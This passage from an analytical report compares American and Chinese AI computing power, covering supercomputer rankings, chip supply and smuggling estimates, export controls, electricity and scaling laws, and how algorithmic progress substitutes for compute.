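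The two figures measure different things. The larger is the sum of the theoretical peak speeds, at low precision, of AI chips across the whole country. The smaller is the sum of the measured speeds, at 64 bits, of the supercomputers that owners chose to enter in the TOP500 ranking. Most AI data centres, in China or anywhere else, never appear in that ranking because their owners have no reason to run a 64-bit test that their customers don't care about. The larger figure is not secret, since a vice-minister's department published it.

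The article acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. It estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be equivalent to between 120 and 230 at the TOP500's precision, which lowers the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700. That conversion divides by 8 to 16, about the ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speeds on current accelerators, so the article also seems to assume that the ministry measures performance at 16-bit precision.

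The ratio then fell sharply when one laboratory entered one machine, LineShine, in the TOP500. China's machines on the list now come to about 2.5 exaflops. The ministry's June total is about 875 times that, or roughly 55 to 110 times at the same precision. China had not gained or revealed thousands of exaflops in the meantime. Because a single entry can change the ratio this much, it is not a useful measure of how much compute a country is hiding.

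A similar gap exists worldwide. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the biggest known AI data centres hold the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s. That is about 15,600 exaflops at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the combined total for all 500 machines in the November ranking at 19.57 exaflops. By the reasoning behind the headline, the world has 800 times as much compute as is reported, but Epoch found most of it from public sources such as permits and satellite images.

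Secrecy explains part of the Chinese gap. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, said in 2023 that Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their most advanced machines as tensions with Washington grew. China has 18 systems in the November ranking, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). TOP500 (2026) reports that no other big Chinese system has joined LineShine in the ranking. But the missing machines are mostly scientific supercomputers, and even a dozen the size of LineShine would explain only about 10 to 20 per cent of the ministry's total once that total is converted to 64 bits.

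### Idle capacity in state-backed centres

Some of the compute in the ministry's total is idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built capacity was unused. In July Reuters reported that many centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments had encouraged developers, often investors with no experience of AI, to build hundreds of centres. Many of these centres were too far from large cities to serve users quickly, or had chips that AI companies did not want.

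Demand has since risen sharply. China's daily token use in March 2026 was more than 1,000 times what it was two years earlier. In July an executive at Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, told 杨 that computing power was in short supply. Li also denied that there was a glut, although he said some people might be exaggerating demand. In October Sugon reported that its Zhengzhou cluster was close to full load, according to Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware*. The last three claims come from sellers of computing equipment, who would be expected to describe demand as strong.

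Officials have been less emphatic. He Baohong, chief engineer of a government research academy, told a conference in September that the focus of policy had shifted from building computing facilities to whether businesses could find and use them. The industry ministry's chief engineer promised that China would use its computing power more efficiently. Neither said how much of that power is in use, but they would have little reason to make better use a priority if most centres were already full.

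A country can easily be short of computing power while some of its capacity sits idle. A company that wants 10,000 good accelerators in one building cannot use 50 half-empty centres with 200 older ones each instead, especially if these come from several manufacturers and need different software. Idle capacity of this kind is therefore not much of a reserve for an AGI project, though the national platform can send small jobs to these centres, and they can serve finished models to customers.

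ChinaTalk's Skeptic took the scattering of chips among such centres as a sign that officials did not expect AGI soon. Beijing has responded to the glut by connecting the centres and offering small businesses cheap access, which fits the aim of spreading AI through the economy.

### Whether either programme could train a frontier model

The largest state machines are much smaller than the largest private clusters. In November Epoch estimated that two sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, together held the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s. That is close to the upper estimate for all the AI computing in the Chinese ministry's total. The table shows the state machines in the same unit, based on their peak 16-bit speeds, so they would do less in practice.

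| Machine | Who runs it | Chips | Main purpose | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon 8000 | China's National Supercomputing Internet | 100,000 Chinese accelerators | Science, industry and AI for many users | 25,000–50,000 | Complete since July 2026 |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre, Shenzhen | About 45,000 Chinese processors | Science | About 11,000 | Running |
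| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | About 44,500 AMD accelerators | Nuclear weapons simulation | About 44,000 | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne, US | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwells | AI for science | About 25,000 | Due in first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, US | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | AI for science | About 250,000 | Announced October 2025 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | AMD accelerators | AI for science | No estimate | Due in early 2026 |
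| Discovery | Oak Ridge, US | AMD accelerators | Science and AI | No estimate | Due in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene | SpaceX; OpenAI and partners | Mostly Nvidia | Training and running general models | 2.12 million together | Running and growing |

Which machine is faster depends on the precision of the calculations. LineShine ranks above El Capitan in the TOP500, but El Capitan has about four times as much 16-bit computing power because it uses accelerators, which LineShine lacks. El Capitan is also about twice as fast on a TOP500 test that mixes high and low precision.

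A training run as large as Grok 4's would take about ten years at the speed LineShine reached on its satellite model. Sugon 8000 could finish it in nine or ten months if its 50 exaflops are at 16 bits and all 100,000 accelerators worked together at 40 per cent of their peak. Li says they can't do that yet for a large model. On 10,000 accelerators, a scale developers have used successfully, the run would take about eight years. That many accelerators would still be enough for smaller models. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1, needed less than a hundredth of Grok 4's computation and would take about three weeks.

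Solstice could complete the same run in about two months. On paper, this American system is the public machine best suited to training a frontier model, and it would have five to ten times the AI computing power of Sugon 8000. The Energy Department has not said that it will use Solstice to train one. Companies that share its computing time might use their part for general models, but they have much larger clusters of their own.

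Size is only part of the question, because a government could also reserve a smaller machine for one project. Sugon's account suggests that its cluster is instead shared among many jobs. In October it was running more than 6,000 tasks at once. If these occupied all 100,000 accelerators, each task used about 17 on average. That average could hide one large training run, but a machine central to a national effort to build AGI would not normally run thousands of other jobs.

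The strongest evidence on the other side is that Chinese officials want bigger clusters and cite large models as one reason. China's 2026 government work report made very large AI clusters a national priority, and Sugon wants to work with model developers until they can use all 100,000 accelerators in its cluster. If they succeed, the state will have a machine that could train a model about as large as the leading American models of 2025, and Beijing could reserve that machine. Sugon has begun work on a second cluster of the same size with a Beijing institute that applies AI to science. Like the first, it is meant for both scientific computing and AI.

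## How much AI computing power each country can use

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, so counting state supercomputers reveals little about whether China has the means to build AGI. The better measure is the total computing power that each country's companies can use. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* put the American total at more than 30 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. Estimates for China made this year range from under 3 million to about 6 million.

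### Counting China's chips

Nobody publishes a full count of the chips available to Chinese companies, so analysts estimate four sources of supply separately and add them up. The most detailed public attempt, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), converts each chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit speeds.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
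| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. About half of this imported supply is Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100s because they are slow at arithmetic. However, the H20 has fast memory and may run finished models better than an H100 does. The total therefore understates China's capacity to run models for customers.

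Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of the trade, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If all the allegations were true, the total would be 375,000 at the highest detection rate and 3 million at the lowest. As a check, Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. This gave a central estimate of 700,000, fairly close to the 530,000 based on the allegations, given how uncertain both methods are. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells.

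Trade statistics also point to a large flow of servers from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Two checks support ChinaTalk's total. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a different analyst, estimates how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also arrives at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, although the second admits that their errors might happen to cancel out. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision, that is about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

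ChinaTalk's newer model is harder to reconcile with official figures. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that rented chips equal about 1.2 million H100s and make up a fifth of China's supply. That implies a total of about 6 million, with 4.8 million inside China. The industry ministry's total for June equals at most 2.2 million, and at the past year's growth rate it would have reached only about 3.4 million by November. Owners of smuggled chips may not report them, which would explain some of the difference, but the new model's estimate may also be too high. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

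Published estimates of how much of China's compute is rented vary widely because they depend on how many other chips are counted. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November, although its estimate of the quantity rose slightly, because the new model included more chips of other kinds. The Institute for Progress puts the share at 24 per cent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models.

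On these figures, American companies have between five and eleven times as much compute as Chinese ones. That is a large disadvantage, but it doesn't rule out a Chinese AGI programme. A training run of Grok 4's size could be completed in about five months on 100,000 H100s, and China has many times that number. It would be difficult to get enough of them into one place and take them away from paying customers. The Chinese government could not count on the chips that Chinese companies rent, because they are in countries such as Malaysia, where the US government can put pressure on the owners.

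### What limits Chinese chip production

Chips from Chinese designers are the only one of the four supplies that Washington cannot cut off directly, so future production of these chips matters most. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power they have provided so far.

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on each silicon wafer. The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random, so yield drops exponentially as dies get larger. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September estimate by CNAS that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, had a yield of 26 per cent on its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. If that 26 per cent applied to a die of 665 square millimetres, shrinking the die to 400 would raise the yield to about 44 per cent, and more dies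 would fit on each wafer. Huawei shrank its dies by this much between its 2025 and 2026 accelerators, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

The dies then need memory. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it working. HBM is currently Huawei's tightest bottleneck. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, but only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. It expects another 750,000 to use a slower type of memory, and the remaining 510,000 to depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

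Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei. Epoch expects the stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might make the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2028, when Nvidia could be making the equivalent of nearly 100 million.

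That forecast depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch uses an industry estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. The supply of working memory also depends on how much of that output is usable. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, meets that standard.

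Past output of "Chinese" chips is also a poor guide to what China can make by itself. According to Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which a Chinese company ordered on Huawei's behalf. Heim, then at RAND, estimated that they would provide as much compute as a million H100s. Much of what ChinaTalk counts as domestic supply therefore came from TSMC, which now has to refuse such orders.

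### Why one set of figures puts China ahead

A white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gives China 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States 31 per cent (cited in Qian and Liu, 2025, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*). A United Nations report, by contrast, gives the United States about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers.

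The UN figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which is probably their source. Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 large AI machines and added up their peak speeds. They estimated that these machines had only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, because many owners publish nothing. They also assigned each machine to the country where it is located, so chips in Malaysia that are rented to ByteDance count as Malaysian. Both this rule and the secrecy of Chinese owners make China's share look too small. American companies also keep some machines secret, which makes China's share look larger.

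Machines missing from the dataset could explain the difference between the two sets of figures only if Pilz and colleagues had found a far smaller share of China's compute than of America's. The dataset shows the United States with five times as much compute as China. If China actually had a quarter more than the United States, as the academy's figures imply, Pilz and colleagues must have been more than six times as likely to find American compute as Chinese compute. For example, if their data covered 15 per cent of the world's total, they would have found about 36 per cent of American compute but only 6 per cent of Chinese compute. If they were only twice as likely to find American compute, the United States would have about 65 per cent of the world's compute and China about 26 per cent.

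Qian and Liu do not explain what the academy counted. Its white papers have generally estimated intelligent computing from several years of AI server shipments. In principle, that covers the whole world, including small and scattered machines that Pilz and colleagues left out. But the method does not track whether anyone has switched the servers on, and China built many data centres that stood half empty. It may also miss much American capacity, since Google installs accelerators of its own design in its own buildings without selling them as servers.

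Chip sales fit the UN's figure of 15 per cent for China's share much better than the figure of 39 per cent. ChinaTalk's April estimate for China, which includes rented chips, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 per cent of the 20 million that Epoch counted worldwide. Without the rented chips, China's share would be 9 per cent. The UN figure also excludes rented machines, so its close match with the 14 per cent is partly luck. Even so, it is very hard to find enough chips in the sales records for China to have 39 per cent.

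### The export rules of 2025 and 2026

American policy on these chips has changed direction several times in two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped the amounts many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes its replacement, which was mostly guidance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American rules. It also told them to treat requests to train models for Chinese customers as a warning sign. Renting chips to Chinese companies generally remained legal.

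Washington stopped direct sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after which Beijing restricted them. In December, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much faster chip, to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS has since approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, according to the opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so if all of these were H200s and all arrived, they would add almost a third to ChinaTalk's April total. Most have not arrived, because Beijing has in effect blocked them to protect Chinese chipmakers. Hindustan Times reports that a large number are said to be in Hong Kong.

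Under the November 2026 rule, operators need a licence to rent Chinese customers about 760 H100s' worth of compute or more. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres sharing work count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The rule also covers chips already installed. Operators with large Chinese customers have until February to get a licence or drop those customers.

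A second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except certain American-linked buyers. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. A third part makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu as a result.

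How much compute the rule takes away from China depends on its exceptions and enforcement. It exempts chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the next video or product to show someone. According to ChinaTalk, the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting happens, belong to a company that gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a chip was ranking videos or training a model. The rule also does not yet address Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

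There is also some doubt about whether BIS has the legal authority to make this rule. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. The House passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not. A data centre operator could cite this history in a court challenge to the rule.

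BIS has refused some large requests. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled China's rented supply, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. If enforcement is strict, the chips that Chinese companies give up may go to American companies, which are short of places to put new data centres. That would widen the American lead by increasing American computing power as well as reducing China's.

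### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two directions that American policy might take after the November rule. It divided the compute installed in the United States by all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

In the looser scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces the rule on renting, stops most smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than China.

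| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Stricter controls double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12 times, because new Chinese factories cannot replace the lost chips within a year. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as American policy. A fivefold lead could result from looser American controls and disappointing Chinese chip production, or from tighter controls and successful Chinese production.

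Ratios exaggerate some of these differences. If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case, China would have 20 or 33 units under looser controls and 6 or 20 under stricter ones, depending on how much its chipmakers produce. Strong chip production and looser controls each add about 14 units, with or without the other. The increase in the US lead from 5 times to 17 times looks large mainly because China has so little compute to begin with.

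Rhodium's strong-production case is probably optimistic. In a generous calculation for 2030, Epoch assumes that China increases the number of wafers it devotes to HBM 18-fold. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. For China's whole stock to reach a fifth of America's by 2030 under strict controls, as Rhodium's case requires, other Chinese companies would probably have to grow very fast too, or a large share of Nvidia's chips would have to go to other countries.

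Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, in which Washington fears Chinese retaliation too much to enforce the controls fully and Beijing keeps replacing American chips anyway.

### Money and electricity

American companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would make about $764 billion of capital investments in 2026, roughly 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

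The money also buys less computing power in China. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and performs 13.5 petaflops at 4 bits, while Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip, which performs 2 petaflops. A dollar spent on the B300 therefore buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic. If companies in both countries spent the same fraction of their budgets on chips, and the Chinese companies bought only from Huawei, the American companies would get about 25 times as much new compute. The real figure is lower because Chinese companies still get Nvidia chips. For work that depends on memory speed, the two chips offer about the same value for money.

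China has the advantage in electricity, having added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. That shortfall is nearly as large as the 56 gigawatts that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects all American data centres to have at the end of 2026. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 49 gigawatts would run about 35 million of them.

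Figures from Heffernan, a market commentator, suggest that energy won't decide the contest soon, although he concludes that it will decide it. He estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of this year. Another power station in China would therefore add almost no AI compute, because there would be no chips for it to power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly identifies energy as the main limit on new data centres outside China and chips as the limit on China's total compute.

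Cheap power helps Huawei make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together, despite the higher electricity bill. One of its systems joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's equivalent joins 72. This approach only works if Huawei has the extra chips. Electricity would matter much more if Chinese chip production grew as fast as in Rhodium's strong case while American data centres were still waiting for grid connections.

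### Whether export controls slow China or speed it up

Daniel Castro, who runs a Washington think tank with corporate supporters, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the controls have backfired. He writes that five years ago Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese programmers wrote for Nvidia's software. In his account, the controls persuaded them that American supplies could disappear at any time, so they moved to Huawei, which now has guaranteed customers and money for research. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes the related argument that China would be easier to influence if it depended on American chips.

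Supporters of the controls focus on quantities of chips and computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It still projected that Huawei's compute output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster and improving each chip more. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller expects the November rule to worsen the shortage, since rented chips might otherwise have provided a third of China's compute next year.

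Castro is probably right that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to switch, but selling them more American chips now would not necessarily make them switch back. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia can compete. If so, American chips would add to China's total without taking customers from Huawei. The Chinese government also seems determined to have its own chip industry whether or not Washington allows the sales. Its regulators have reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and it blocked the H200 after Washington had approved it.

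Castro's side has a better argument about software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Companies without Nvidia chips would have to keep working on the problem, and Huawei would learn from each failure. Epoch considers this a plausible way for Huawei's software to catch up, although it thinks the process has barely started.

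The same policy can therefore slow Chinese companies for several years and leave them more independent afterwards. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and that Alibaba will train more of its models on chips it designs itself. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no chip business and fewer stockpiled chips, so they are likely to suffer more.

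How long the slowdown lasts depends heavily on machines that the controls still allow China to buy. SMIC prints its chips with immersion lithography systems, most of them from the Dutch company ASML. China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these systems. Nick Brown, a researcher who favours a ban on selling them to China, told ChinaTalk that at this rate China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Castro's reasoning suggests that a ban would push China to build its own machines sooner, but China has been trying for years. A Shanghai company announced one in 2023, and no chip factory has yet put it to use.

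## How compute, algorithms and data each add to progress

American companies have roughly five to eleven times as much compute as Chinese ones, but that doesn't make their best models five to eleven times as good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to frontier AI. A developer with fewer chips can partly make up for the shortage with better algorithms or data. How much a very large computer would help a country reach AGI depends on how far algorithms and data can substitute for compute.

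### Scaling laws

Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. If a model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, the training compute *C*, in FLOP, is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

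Qwen3-Max, a model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 1 trillion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to Luong. The formula therefore gives 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but Luong puts the total at only 1.5 × 10^25. The likely reason is that Qwen3-Max is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only those parameters count towards *N*, and there are about 70 billion of them, judging by Luong's figures.

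The best-known early laws come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They found that loss falls as a power of parameters, data or compute when the other resources are plentiful. For data, the formula is

*L* = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095

Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 20 per cent. A further 20 per cent reduction would take ten times as much data again. Parameters and compute follow the same pattern with different exponents, so each further improvement requires a much larger increase than the one before.

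The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 are now mostly of historical interest. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models, and their formula calls for only 3.5 times as much data when compute grows 100 times. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally, which means ten times as much of each for the same increase in compute. The 2020 experiments had used small models and left some parameters out of the count. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that correcting the balance between parameters and data was enough to cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models.

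Later versions of the law also include a minimum loss, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Gundlach and colleagues found that the avoidable loss falls with compute to the power 0.093, while the DeepMind team's exponent was 0.154. Ten times as much compute would therefore remove between 19 and 30 per cent of the avoidable loss. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that these formulas "are not absolute", since their form and numbers can change with a model's design and size. The formulas also don't predict which tasks a model can do at a given loss, so nobody can use them to calculate how much compute AGI would need.

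### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The original scaling laws cover only pre-training on bulk text. Luong notes that OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its last model to rely mainly on more pre-training. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models spend longer on each answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems or software bugs, and training strengthens whatever it did in its successful attempts. The model learns little from each attempt, because an attempt may be thousands of tokens long and yield only a pass or a fail. A model that never succeeds learns almost nothing, so developers still need to start from a strong pre-trained model.

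Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' questions. That probably helps Chinese companies a little, because the many Nvidia H20s they own suit this work better than they suit pre-training. Developers can also spread the attempts over several clusters more easily than a pre-training run.

Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But each answer costs more to produce, and the company pays that extra cost every time somebody asks a question, whereas it pays for pre-training only once.

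A country's total compute matters even after it has trained a good model. If China and the United States had identical models but the United States had ten times as much compute, it could run ten times as many copies or spend ten times as much compute on each answer. With chatbots, it could serve more customers. If the models could do AI research, it would have ten times as many automated researchers, which is a major reason people who expect recursive self-improvement care so much about chips.

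### Effective compute and the pace of algorithmic progress

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, each FLOP achieves as much as three did under the old method. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

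Physical compute is fairly easy to estimate, but algorithmic efficiency is harder. The usual estimate, that efficiency improves about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less compute the later ones needed for the same performance. Models with better algorithms usually also had more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues report a critic's argument that correcting for this might reduce the total gain by a factor of ten.

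Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. Ho and colleagues used overlapping results to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then fitted

capability = *k* × ln(*C*) + *b*

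where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta had used the same algorithms and data for every size within a generation. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

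The plausible range for the annual gain is 1 to 50 times, where 1 means no progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which is estimated from only four models in each generation. Using Llama 2 gives an annual gain of 4 times, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20 times. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because the larger models in that generation improved less with extra compute, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they trust that result less.

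The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

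These estimates differ partly because they track different models. Ho and colleagues' figure of 6 is based on the most capable models, whose developers wanted the best result and did not need to economise. The MIRI figure is based on the most economical models. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9.

The MIRI figure also includes some gains that didn't come from better training algorithms. Many of the models it covers are reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, and training compute doesn't include this. Some small models learned from the outputs of larger ones, whose compute isn't counted either. Ho and colleagues left such models out. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on the tests.

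Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing the usual assumptions can change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. A range of 2 to 20 is about as precise as this evidence allows. The higher end is more relevant to a country that wants to reproduce what others have already done, and the lower end to one that wants to reach AGI first.

### Why better algorithms also take compute

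A country short of chips will also find it harder to catch up through better algorithms, because finding them takes chips. Developers test ideas on smaller models before an expensive training run, and many ideas fail. A company with more compute can run more and larger tests.

Some improvements save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of recent years. The most important was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. At the smallest scale, everything they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested brought the total to 76, far below the 22,000 in the 2024 paper.

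They think scale explains most of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got larger, and they extrapolate that it reached 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. With the corrected scaling law and some smaller gains, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected law provided 88 per cent of it. Much of the progress that researchers had attributed to a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from two old ones, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

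The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. But if it is broadly right, a company with little compute gets less out of a new method and may not notice a good one, because the benefit looks ordinary in a small test.

The leading Chinese companies are not small by this standard, however. Qwen3-Max used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the study's typical model of 2023, so Alibaba can get most of the benefit of any method it knows about. It is at a disadvantage in finding new methods, but it can avoid much of that work if an American company finds them first and the idea spreads. A shortage of chips can also encourage invention. Luong attributes Chinese advances in efficiency partly to the shortage, and credits DeepSeek with popularising very large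 mixture-of-experts models among open developers.

### Converting a compute gap into months

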